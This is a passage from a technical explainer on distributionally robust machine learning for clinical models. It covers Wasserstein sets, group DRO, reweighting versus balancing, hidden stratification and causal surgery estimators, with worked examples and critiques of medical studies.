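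Developers have added such penalties for decades to stop models from fitting chance patterns in a small sample, a practice called regularisation. A hospital with a lasso model therefore already has a Wasserstein guarantee, even if nobody intended one. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) extends the equivalence to other regression and classification methods, and traces the general idea to work on least squares by El Ghaoui and Lebret in 1997.

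The equivalence means that the penalty's weight is the radius. Developers usually choose this weight by cross-validation, holding out each part of the training data in turn and keeping the weight whose models best predict the held-out patients. Those patients come from the same hospital as the rest of the training data, so the resulting radius may not be large enough to cover the shift to another hospital.

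### How the radius depends on the number of features

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn work out how large the set must be to contain the population behind the sample. They assume that extreme values are exponentially rare, which is always true when the values are bounded. For a large enough sample of $n$ patients with $m$ recorded values each (the case $m=2$ needs a slightly different formula), the radius

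$$\varepsilon_n=\Big(\frac{\ln(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/\max(m,2)}$$

is enough with probability at least $1-\delta$. The model's expected loss in that population is then no higher than its worst-case risk over the set. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $m$ and on how rare extreme values are.

Because of the exponent, the radius shrinks slowly as patients are added when each patient has many recorded values. Halving the radius takes about a thousand ($2^{10}$) times as many patients with ten recorded values, and about a million times as many with twenty. If the fraction in the brackets is 1/10,000, the radius is 0.01 for one recorded value, 0.40 for ten and 0.83 for fifty. These figures ignore the fact that the constants also change.

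Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call this radius too conservative in practice and recommend setting it by cross-validation or resampling. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2017) also show that if the developer bounds the coefficients in advance, the dependence on the number of features mostly disappears and the error shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$.

The radius $\varepsilon_n$ accounts only for sampling error, so protection against a shift needs a fixed addition to it. If the transport cost is an ordinary distance and the new hospital's population lies at distance $D$ from the old one's, the triangle inequality shows that a radius of $\varepsilon_n+D$ covers the new population. More records from the old hospital reduce $\varepsilon_n$ but give no information about $D$.

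### A certificate for neural networks

A neural network has no single coefficient that limits how fast its loss can change. Gao and Chen (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, show that for many losses Wasserstein training asymptotically amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the data (its gradient). This is an approximation, and Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, sought a bound that a developer can compute.

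They replace the fixed radius with a price $\gamma$ per unit of cost. For each training record $z_0$, the computer looks for the altered record that raises the loss most after paying for the alteration:

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\max_z\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

After altering a patient's record, the training method adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the altered record, then moves on to the next patient. The experiments penalize changes by the squared distance between the original and altered inputs, and do not allow outcomes to change. The method takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

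The certificate follows from the definition. The loss on any altered record is at most $\phi_\gamma(z_0)+\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$. Averaging over a plan whose average cost is at most $\rho$ gives

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma].$$

For example, if the loss rises by 0.5 per mmol/L everywhere and $\gamma$ is 1.25, the computer alters each lactate by 0.2, which adds 0.1 to the loss and incurs a penalty of 0.05. For a radius of $\rho=0.2^2=0.04$, the bound exceeds the ordinary loss by $0.05+0.05=0.1$, as in the logistic example. The developer can compute the bound for any radius, but it is tightest when the radius equals the average squared alteration that the computer made. The developer therefore chooses $\gamma$ first and learns afterwards which radius it corresponds to.

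The bound is valid only if the computer finds the true maximum for each patient. Sinha and colleagues guarantee this when the loss is smooth in the inputs and the penalty for changing those inputs exceeds the loss's greatest curvature, because the search then has a single peak. A high penalty means a small radius, so the certificate covers small to moderate changes. With a lower penalty, the search may stop at a lower peak and understate the worst case, and the method becomes a heuristic like its competitors. In their tests, it did worse than some of them against large changes. Networks built from ReLUs, a very common component with a kink that makes the loss non-smooth, get no guarantee at any penalty, and finding the worst change for them is NP-hard.

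Sampling error also adds a term that grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues concede that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit this term when they plot the certificate. Their experiments used artificial points, handwritten digits and a control task, with no patient data. The certificate improves on methods that offer no bound, but a hospital could not yet cite it as a limit on a clinical model's error.

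### What should a change cost?

In medicine, choosing the cost function, which sets how much each change in a recorded value counts, is harder than the mathematics. Suppose a model has coefficients of 0.5 per mmol/L rise in lactate and 0.02 per mmHg fall in blood pressure. If the developer adds up changes in raw units, a 1 mmol/L change in lactate counts the same as a 1 mmHg change in blood pressure, although the first can change a patient's treatment and the second is within ordinary measurement error. At a radius of 0.2, the worst case adds 0.1 to the loss, all through lactate.

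Suppose the developer instead asks clinicians, and they consider a 0.2 mmol/L difference in lactate between analysers as plausible as a 10 mmHg difference between ways of taking blood pressure. Each of these changes then counts as a distance of 1. At a radius of 1, the worst case adds $10\times0.02=0.2$ through blood pressure, whereas lactate could add only 0.1, so training now shrinks the blood-pressure coefficient first. Many developers avoid choosing these scales by dividing each input by its standard deviation, but the standard deviation measures how patients differ within one hospital, which may have little to do with how measurements differ between hospitals.

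The cost of changing an input can also be infinite, which Sinha and colleagues note restricts the alterations to chosen inputs. A developer might set an infinite cost for age, since hospitals rarely record it wrongly. The set then excludes any hospital with a different age distribution, so this choice is sensible only if the developer is worried about measurement alone.

Distances are harder to define when tests are missing. Models often represent a test that nobody ordered by a typical value and a marker, which is 1 if the test is missing and 0 otherwise. If the typical lactate is 1.0 and a newly tested patient has 1.2, adding up the changes gives a distance of $0.2+1=1.2$. Most of that comes from the marker, whose scale is a programming convention. At a radius of 0.2, about 17% of patients could go from untested to tested. Hospitals do introduce protocols that raise the share of patients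 tested from 40% to 90%, but that change would have an average distance of 0.6 and fall outside the set. A developer who wants to cover it should calculate its average distance before setting the radius.

If the cost of changing a patient's outcome is infinite, as in the formula for logistic regression, every population in the set has the same death rate as the training data. If that rate is 10%, a hospital where 12% of patients die is outside the set at any radius. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) interpret the infinite cost as a belief that the inputs determine the outcome and that outcomes are recorded without error, which they call untenable in most applications. They suggest a finite cost $\kappa$. With $\kappa=4$ and a radius of 0.2, the outcome may change for up to 5% of patients.

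That would be enough for the pneumonia example. The new admission policy raises asthmatic patients' mortality by 12 percentage points, so if one patient in ten has asthma, the outcome changes for 1.2% of all patients, which counts as a shift of 0.048. Protection of this kind penalizes confident predictions by adding a term to the worst-case loss. A patient can contribute to that term only if the model gave the actual outcome a very high probability (above 88% when the coefficient is 0.5).

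### Medical applications

Much of the medical work comes from a group at Boston University. Chen and Paschalidis (2017), in *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization*, wanted to find patients who had received an abnormally high radiation dose in a CT scan. Their approach is to predict the dose from the patient and the type of exam, and flag patients whose actual dose is far from the prediction. This works only if the abnormal doses in the training data do not distort the predictions. Their model minimises

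$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-\beta\cdot x_i|+\varepsilon\,\|(-\beta,1)\|_*,$$

where the extra 1 appears because the dose itself may change too. Unlike robust training by reweighting, this does not give outliers extra weight, since the penalty is the same whatever the individual errors are. Some of the resistance to outliers comes from using the absolute error instead of its square, which the two researchers chose for that reason. They report a much higher AUC for detecting outliers than a standard robust regression method achieved, but on synthetic data, so the result concerns contaminated records and not a change of hospital. Their later monograph, *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021), extends the framework to classification, treatment decisions and other problems.

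In *Distributionally Robust Image Classifiers for Stroke Diagnosis in Accelerated MRI* (2023), Hao, Shen and colleagues studied stroke diagnosis from faster brain scans. An MRI scanner can save time by recording only part of the signal, but the images are blurrier, and networks trained on clean images then miss strokes. The researchers took 6,533 image slices from 226 patients at one stroke centre and degraded them artificially by deleting part of the signal or adding random noise. An ordinary network had an AUC of around 95% on clean images. Under the most extreme deletion, its AUC fell to 74.5%, while the robust version reached 83.1%. With added noise, the robust version's largest gain over the ordinary network was 16.9 percentage points.

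Hao and colleagues learned the cost of changing an image from pairs of clean and degraded images, so that degrading a slice had a low cost and turning a normal slice into a stroke slice had a high one. That probably helped, but it also means they tested the network on the kind of damage that had shaped its uncertainty set. They split the data at random by slice, so slices from one patient could end up in both the training and the test data, which tends to inflate every method's results. They did not test on data from any other hospital or scanner. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, a review of methods that rebuild images from partial signals, reports that real MRI data vary with the hardware, the manufacturer's scanning protocol, the patients and the part of the body. The 8.6-point gain under simulated deletion is encouraging for faster scanning at that centre,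 but it is little evidence of how the network would handle those differences.

Jin, Wise and Paschalidis (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Learning in Survival Analysis*, applied the method to the Cox model, which predicts how soon an event such as death will happen. Their Wasserstein set allows the inputs and the recorded times to change, but their derivation keeps fixed whether the event was observed. The result is again a penalty on the coefficients, plus a term for the times. They measured performance with the C-index, which resembles the AUC but measures how well the model ranks patients by who has the event sooner.

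Their first dataset covered 500 heart-attack patients in Worcester, Massachusetts. The researchers replaced between one and eight of the inputs with random numbers. The robust model had the highest C-index when they replaced the most inputs. They call this a distributional shift, but random blood pressure values resemble a database error more than a difference between hospitals.

The second dataset covered 8,739 women in the United States and Canada and was used to predict miscarriage. The researchers added noise to some of the records. When they corrupted 20% of the records at the highest severity, the C-index was 0.565 for the robust model, 0.548 for the ordinary Cox model and 0.563 for the elastic net, a standard form of regularisation. All three are close to chance. Both of the paper's results tables include the setting with 20% of records corrupted at medium severity, but the robust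 model's C-index is 0.562 in one and 0.568 in the other. That difference is larger than the robust model's lead over the elastic net in most of the comparisons, so the data do not establish an advantage over ordinary regularisation. A lead this small is about what one would expect from the equivalence between robust training and regularisation.

Hu and Chen's earlier robust Cox model, which relies on reweighting, had the lowest C-index, 0.508, at the highest severity. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model's focus on fairness between groups. The result is also consistent with what Zhai and colleagues found about reweighting and corrupted records, although Hu and Chen's method differs in other ways, including how it splits the sample.

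## What is protected when the developer names the patient groups or hospitals?

A developer often knows something about how future patients may differ that a radius cannot express. A company that runs two hospitals knows which hospital each patient came from, and most records include age and sex. In group DRO, the developer uses such information to name groups of patients, then trains the model for the worst case over every possible change in the groups' proportions.

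### The worst mixture is the worst group

Let $P_1,\dots,P_m$ be the distributions of inputs and outcomes in $m$ named groups. The uncertainty set contains all their mixtures:

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g:\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g=1\Big\}.$$

If $R_g$ is the model's expected loss in group $g$, then for any mixture

$$\sum_g q_gR_g\ \le\ \sum_g q_g\max_h R_h\ =\ \max_h R_h.$$

The worst-case risk across all mixtures of the named groups is the loss in the worst group, because no mixture has a higher average loss and a population made up only of that group matches it. If a model is wrong for 10% of patients at one hospital and 20% at another, it is wrong for at most 20% of patients in any mixture of the two, as long as nothing changes within either hospital. The 20% is also subject to sampling error. If it comes from 56 test patients, its 95% confidence interval runs from about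 10% to 30%.

Group DRO doesn't require the developer to choose a radius. It fully covers a named group that makes up 1% of patients, whereas a cap on the weights would have to be 100 to do the same. However, a cap also covers unnamed groups if they are large enough.

Naming hospitals can protect against some concept shifts. In the pneumonia example, suppose the two named hospitals differ only in admission policy, with one sending 90% of its asthmatic patients to intensive care and the other 10%. Their mixtures cover every policy in between, with mortality among asthmatic patients ranging from 6.5% to 18.5%. A third hospital that sends none of its asthmatic patients to intensive care has a mortality of 20% among them, so it lies outside the set.

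A developer with data from one hospital could instead form four groups, by whether patients had asthma and whether they died. Mixtures of these groups can have any mortality rate among asthmatic patients. Researchers often group cases by outcome for classification, but this can ruin a model whose users read the predicted risk. Suppose 5% of patients die and the inputs carry no information about who will. Ordinary training predicts a 5% risk for everyone, so the logarithmic loss is 3.0 on patients who die and 0.05 on those who live. Group DRO with deaths and survivors as the groups minimizes the larger loss by predicting a 50% risk for everyone. Both losses are then 0.69, but the predicted risk is ten times the observed rate.

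*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which clinical tests their doctors ordered, since ordering habits may change. If a new protocol raised the share of patients tested from 40% to 90%, the guarantee would still hold, provided the newly tested patients resembled those whom doctors already tested. But the newly tested patients are probably healthier, because doctors order tests when they are worried. If so, the tested group would have changed, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

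### The training algorithm

The standard algorithm comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It starts with equal weights for all groups. In each round, the computer multiplies every group's weight by an exponential of the group's loss, rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss:

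$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta R_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta R_h}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla_\theta R_g(\theta).$$

The step sizes $\eta$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. With two groups, weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and $\eta=1$, the products are $0.5e^{0.2}=0.611$ and $0.5e^{0.6}=0.911$. Dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would be 0.69 after another round and 0.98 after ten. But each adjustment of the model lowers the second group's loss, usually at some cost to the first, so the weights tend to settle where the two losses are equal. If the second group's loss stays higher whatever the model does, that group ends up with nearly all the weight. (To save time on large datasets, the published version updates one randomly drawn group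 at a time.)

An earlier algorithm trained at each step only on the group with the highest current loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For their own algorithm, they prove that when losses are convex, the gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps. The proof does not cover the neural networks they wanted to train.

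### The 2019 benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a misleading feature is correlated with the correct answer. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the waterbirds in the training photographs appear against water, so a network can classify most of them from the background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and very few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences relate, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. Each group was a combination of the correct answer and the misleading feature.

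With the usual training settings, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. Accuracy in CelebA's worst group was 41.1% with or without it, and in MultiNLI's it rose only from 65.7% to 66.4%. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training case, so their errors appeared almost entirely on new data. Because the training loss was close to zero in every group, the weights the algorithm gave the groups hardly mattered.

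Group DRO worked once the researchers kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a penalty about a thousand times or more the usual one or by stopping training early. A network that cannot fit everyone has to accept errors somewhere, and the weights then influence which group bears them. With the strong penalty, accuracy in CelebA's worst group was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training. After tuning all methods over the same range of penalties and stopping times, they reported these worst-group accuracies:

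| Dataset | Training cases in smallest group | Ordinary training | Fixed weights that equalise the groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. Part of the gain on Waterbirds came from adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. This adjustment makes training focus more on small groups, where performance on new cases is likely to fall furthest below performance in training. With the strong penalty, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

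These results made group DRO the standard method for named groups, but the networks are now old and the conditions were favourable. For Waterbirds, the researchers built a validation set with many more examples of the rare combinations than the training data had. They note that tuning would be noisier without such a set. A hospital with 56 patients in its smallest group could use only some of them for tuning.

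### Why reweighting often ends where ordinary training does

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why the strong penalty was necessary. Its analysis covers any method that trains by reweighting the cases, whether the weights are fixed, as in importance weighting, or change from round to round, as in group DRO.

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with more inputs than patients. Suppose two patients have inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and outcomes 1 and 0, and the model's three coefficients start at zero. Under the squared loss, each training step adds a multiple of each patient's inputs to the coefficients, so they always have the form $a(1,0,1)+b(0,1,1)$. Only $a=\tfrac23$ and $b=-\tfrac13$ give both correct outcomes, so if training continues until the model fits both patients, the coefficients must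 end at $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. The weights affect how quickly the model fits each patient, but not the final coefficients.

With the logistic loss, the coefficients grow without limit, but their direction settles. Zhai and colleagues show that this direction is again the same for all weightings, as long as the weights converge and none of them goes to zero. It gives the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training cases. They extend the argument to very wide neural networks, and prove for the squared loss that a penalty too weak to worsen the fit hardly helps. If the training error still falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most the order of $\sqrt\epsilon$.

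The theorems assume a linear model or an extremely wide network, trained almost indefinitely. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may behave differently, and that stopping early has helped on easy tasks. The theory also doesn't apply to a logistic regression with 20 inputs and 10,000 patients, which cannot fit every patient exactly and so must trade one group's errors against another's. The theory matters most for large networks trained on a few thousand scans.

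### Balancing the groups instead

A much simpler approach is to discard cases at random from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 photographs. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach with group DRO on the same three datasets and on a collection of online comments, some of them toxic. Averaged over the four, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.8% with balancing and 80.5% with group DRO. Group DRO's advantage came entirely from MultiNLI, where it led by about nine points. On the other three datasets balancing averaged slightly higher, at 82.2% against 81.3%, and it trained about seven times as fast.

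Discarding data can work where reweighting it fails. In the theorems of Zhai and colleagues, the end point of training depends on which cases the training data contain, so removing cases can change it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) adds that when extreme values are common, a difference in group size skews the boundary that lies furthest from the nearest cases, and making the groups equal in size corrects this.

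Balancing trains the model for a single population, the one with equal groups, and doesn't ensure a low error in the worst group. But the guarantee doesn't depend on the training method, so a hospital can balance its data, measure the error in each group on new patients and use the largest as its bound. In medicine, neither balancing nor distributionally robust training is sure to lower that bound. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that neither consistently improved on ordinary training on patient records.

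### When one group is harder to predict

The group with the highest loss is not always the one the model serves worst. In one database that Pfohl and colleagues used, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that gave every patient the death rate of their age group would have a logarithmic loss of 0.17 for the older patients and 0.04 for the younger ones. Group DRO would therefore tend to concentrate on the older patients even if no model could predict their deaths better. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a similar warning about groups with many wrong labels. Pfohl and colleagues tried reducing each group's loss by the loss of always predicting that group's own rate, so that training compares how much the inputs improve predictions in each group.

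Statisticians had already built a method on the same idea. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, consider a linear model for data from several sources, such as hospitals or periods, in which the inputs have the same distribution everywhere but each source $g$ has its own coefficients $b_g$. They score a set of coefficients $\beta$ by its explained variance, which is the reduction in squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone, and choose the $\beta$ whose lowest score is highest:

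$$\beta_{\text{maximin}}=\arg\max_\beta\ \min_g\ \big(2\beta^\top\Sigma b_g-\beta^\top\Sigma\beta\big).$$

The solution is provably the weighted average of the sources' coefficients that is closest to zero, in a distance based on $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the inputs.

Suppose a model predicts length of stay from lactate, and one standard deviation more lactate means 0.5 extra days at one hospital and 2 extra days at another. Minimising the larger of the two hospitals' squared errors gives a coefficient of 1.25, as does pooling the data if the hospitals are equally large. The explained variance at the first hospital is then $2\times1.25\times0.5-1.25^2=-0.31$, so predicting the average stay for every patient there would be more accurate. The maximin coefficient is 0.5, which explains 0.25 at the first hospital and 1.75 at the second. The model then predicts less well at the second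 hospital than it could, but it does better than predicting the average at both.

If the coefficient at the first hospital were −0.5 instead, the maximin coefficient would be zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat a zero as a warning that ordinary regression may be misleading, because the direction of the effect depends on the source. Unusual sources also have limited influence on the maximin coefficient. Adding a third hospital with a coefficient of 10 to the original two would leave it at 0.5, whereas the coefficient that minimises the largest squared error would rise to 5.25.

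In their data example, they predicted the euro–dollar exchange rate from one minute to the next. An ordinary regression with 60 inputs and more than half a million observations did well early in the training period and badly afterwards. They divided the training period into three blocks and treated each as a source, and the maximin model's accuracy was much steadier, including on later data.

*Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2014) estimates the coefficients separately in each source and then combines them, which would suit hospitals that can share summary statistics but not patient records. *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2015) provides confidence regions for large samples. Medical researchers still build on this work. For example, *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and Cai,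 2026) uses data from several sources to update deployed clinical models.

### Groups that nobody named

A diagnosis can include kinds of patients that the records do not distinguish. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the cases it had missed showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without. About 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated and hid the weaker performance on untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal.

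If a developer names "pneumothorax" as a group, the guarantee does not cover a change in the proportion of those patients who have drains. Suppose (again with invented figures) that the network misses 10% of the cases with a drain and 40% of those without. If 80% of cases have drains, it misses 16% of the whole group. In an emergency department where only 40% have drains, it misses 28%, even though the miss rates with and without a drain are unchanged.

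Naming more groups helps only if someone knows which ones to name. In the same paper, a network that detects hip fractures found 98.1% of them overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, a gap the researchers found only because a radiologist had labelled the fractures by type. Demographic groups may not reveal such failures. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that architectural distortion, a subtle change in the pattern of breast tissue, made missed abnormalities more likely even after adjustment for breast density, race and age.

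### What is lost when groups are guessed

Researchers have proposed many ways to infer groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features and compared clusters with high and low error. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, a difference that a person looking through the clusters would probably have noticed. On X-rays of limbs, the clusters barely separated the kinds of abnormality. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a general weakness of clustering, which is that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a scanner produces images, so the network's features may not reveal a group that differs in that way.

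Another method, Just Train Twice, trains an ordinary model briefly, adds extra copies of the cases it got wrong, and trains again. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1%, compared with 76.2% for giving each outcome equal weight. On hospital data, it would also copy any record with an incorrectly recorded outcome that the first model did not predict.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, predict characteristics such as age band and image quality from the image, and use a small labelled sample to correct the predicted probabilities. When group DRO used these groups, its worst-group accuracy rose from 51.5% to 69.9% on retinal photographs and from 48.1% to 61.4% on chest X-rays. However, these gains are over a weak baseline, group DRO with cruder guesses of the groups. On chest X-rays, a method that retrains only the network's last layer reached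 77.7% without their groups and 74.5% with them.

Inexact groups can still help in training. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant features, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the algorithm had the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

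The guarantee, however, then applies to mixtures of the guessed groups. Suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 10% and 40%, and the method assigns 10% of each to the wrong one. If those patients are typical of their true groups, the guessed groups have error rates of 13% and 37%. The developer will promise an error rate of at most 37%, but a hospital that admits only the second group will see 40%. The gap can be wider if the patients whose group is hardest to guess are also those whose outcomes are hardest to predict. If the model is wrong about every patient in the second group whom the method misassigned, that group's true error rate could be 47% while the guessed groups still have error rates of 13% and 37%.

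Only true group labels can rule this out, but developers don't need them for every patient. Idrissi and colleagues found that labels mattered most in the validation data, where developers choose between models. Without validation labels, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell by 14.9 points on average, even though it had every label in training. A hospital that can afford to have a radiologist label only a few hundred scans should therefore use those scans to choose and test the model.

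## What is protected when the developer names the clinical processes that may change?

A developer may know which clinical process will differ at the next hospital without knowing by how much. Prescribing is a typical example, because habits vary between hospitals and may change at any time. The developer can mark prescribing as a process that may change by any amount, then train a model whose predictions do not depend on the prescribing policy. The uncertainty set contains every population that some prescribing policy could produce, so the developer does not have to choose a radius. However, the developer must know a good deal about how the recorded values are generated.

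### Why leaving out features is not enough

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) explains the approach with a model that diagnoses lung cancer. The records show whether a patient has chest pain and takes aspirin, but not whether the patient smokes. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin can relieve the pain. Smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to many smokers.

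A causal graph represents this knowledge with arrows that run from causes to effects. Here they run from smoking to cancer, from smoking to aspirin, and from both cancer and aspirin to chest pain. A selection diagram adds a marker to each variable whose mechanism (the process that sets its value, given its direct causes) may differ between hospitals. In this case only aspirin has a marker, because cancer and aspirin should affect chest pain in the same way everywhere. With $K$ for smoking, $T$ for lung cancer, $A$ for aspirin and $C$ for chest pain, the diagram splits the joint probability into one factor per variable:

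$$P(K,T,A,C)=P(K)\,P(T\mid K)\,P(A\mid K)\,P(C\mid T,A).$$

Only the third factor, the prescribing policy, may change.

No combination of the recorded features here keeps the same relation to cancer under every policy, so the only stable model uses none of them and gives every patient the overall cancer rate. Patients on aspirin have more cancer because more of them smoke, but how much more depends on the policy, so a model that uses aspirin alone is unstable. Using chest pain alone does not help, because the share of cancer patients who feel pain depends on how many of them take aspirin. A model that uses both features still uses aspirin as a proxy for smoking, so it has the same problem as aspirin alone.

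In an invented example, half of the patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so 10% of all patients do. The first hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, so 14.8% of its patients on aspirin have lung cancer. A second hospital gives aspirin to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers, so 5.2% of its patients on aspirin have lung cancer.

### The surgery estimator

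Subbaswamy and colleagues remove the changeable factor from the calculation and keep the rest. They call the result the surgery estimator, because it cuts the arrows that lead into aspirin. The notation $do(A)$ means that the calculation treats each patient's aspirin use as if someone had assigned it without regard to smoking. Nobody's actual treatment changes. Without the policy factor, adding up over smokers and non-smokers gives

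$$P(T,C\mid do(A))=\sum_K P(K)\,P(T\mid K)\,P(C\mid T,A)=P(T)\,P(C\mid T,A),$$

and therefore

$$P(T\mid C,do(A))\ \propto\ P(T)\,P(C\mid T,A).$$

To turn this into a probability, the developer divides by the sum of the values for cancer and no cancer. Both factors can be estimated from the records, even though smoking is missing. An ordinary model learns $P(T\mid C,A)\propto P(T\mid A)\,P(C\mid T,A)$, so it starts from the cancer rate among patients with the same aspirin use, a rate that depends on the policy. The surgery estimator differs only in starting from the cancer rate among all patients.

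Suppose that among patients on aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 5% of the others have chest pain. Without aspirin, the figures are 60% and 20%. For a patient on aspirin who has chest pain, the two products are $0.10\times0.40=0.040$ and $0.90\times0.05=0.045$, so the estimated risk of cancer is $0.040/0.085$, or 47%. The table compares this estimate with that of an ordinary model trained at the first hospital.

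| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cancer rate among patients with pain despite aspirin | 58% | 30% |
| Ordinary model's prediction for them | 58% | 58% |
| Surgery estimator's prediction for them | 47% | 47% |
| Ordinary model's expected squared loss, all patients | 0.076 | 0.090 |
| Surgery estimator's expected squared loss, all patients | 0.079 | 0.082 |

At the second hospital, the ordinary model does no better than predicting a 10% risk for every patient. The surgery estimator does slightly worse than the ordinary model at the first hospital and clearly better at the second. But its prediction of 47% does not match the observed rate at either hospital, and would be correct only where doctors prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking. A stable model can therefore be poorly calibrated, so a hospital that uses its output as a risk estimate should check it against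 local outcomes.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The method searches through possible combinations of features and keeps the stable estimator that predicts best on held-out patients from the training setting. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that any estimator it returns is the same in every setting the diagram allows, and that if it finds nothing, no stable surgery estimator exists. They also prove that, with squared loss, the estimator has the lowest possible worst-case risk if it reduces to an ordinary prediction from a subset of the features, or if it does not depend on the values of the variables with markers. The aspirin example meets neither condition, since the prediction changes with aspirin use. There the estimator is only the best of the relations that carry over to a new hospital without adjustment, and another model could have a lower worst-case risk.

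All of this depends on the diagram being right, and in the lung cancer example it could easily be wrong. Smoking causes heart disease, and heart disease also causes chest pain. If the records do not include heart disease, the diagram needs another route from smoking to pain, and $P(C\mid T,A)$ then changes with the prescribing policy. Redrawing the diagram does not make the estimator valid, because with the extra route the distribution after $do(A)$ is no longer identifiable, meaning the recorded data cannot determine it, however many patients there are. The method could then give only the overall cancer rate.

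The developer must also mark every mechanism that changes. If the next hospital has more smokers, its overall cancer rate is higher, and the factor $P(T)$ is wrong. The developer could mark smoking as well, but then only $P(C\mid T,A)$ would remain. For the patient with pain despite aspirin, this gives $0.40/(0.40+0.05)$, or 89%, at every hospital. That is far too high, because leaving out $P(T)$ amounts to assuming that half of all patients have cancer. The score might still help to rank patients, but doctors could not use it as an estimate of risk.

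### Conditional, interventional and counterfactual predictions

In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) describe three ways to make a prediction stable by disabling the unstable arrows in a causal graph. The three differ in how much useful information they discard.

A conditional distribution uses a subset of the recorded features in the ordinary way. It is the least selective of the three. In the lung cancer example, it discards both aspirin and chest pain to avoid a single unstable arrow. But it can be enough when the records are more complete, as in the pneumonia case, where recording intensive care would have made an ordinary model stable.

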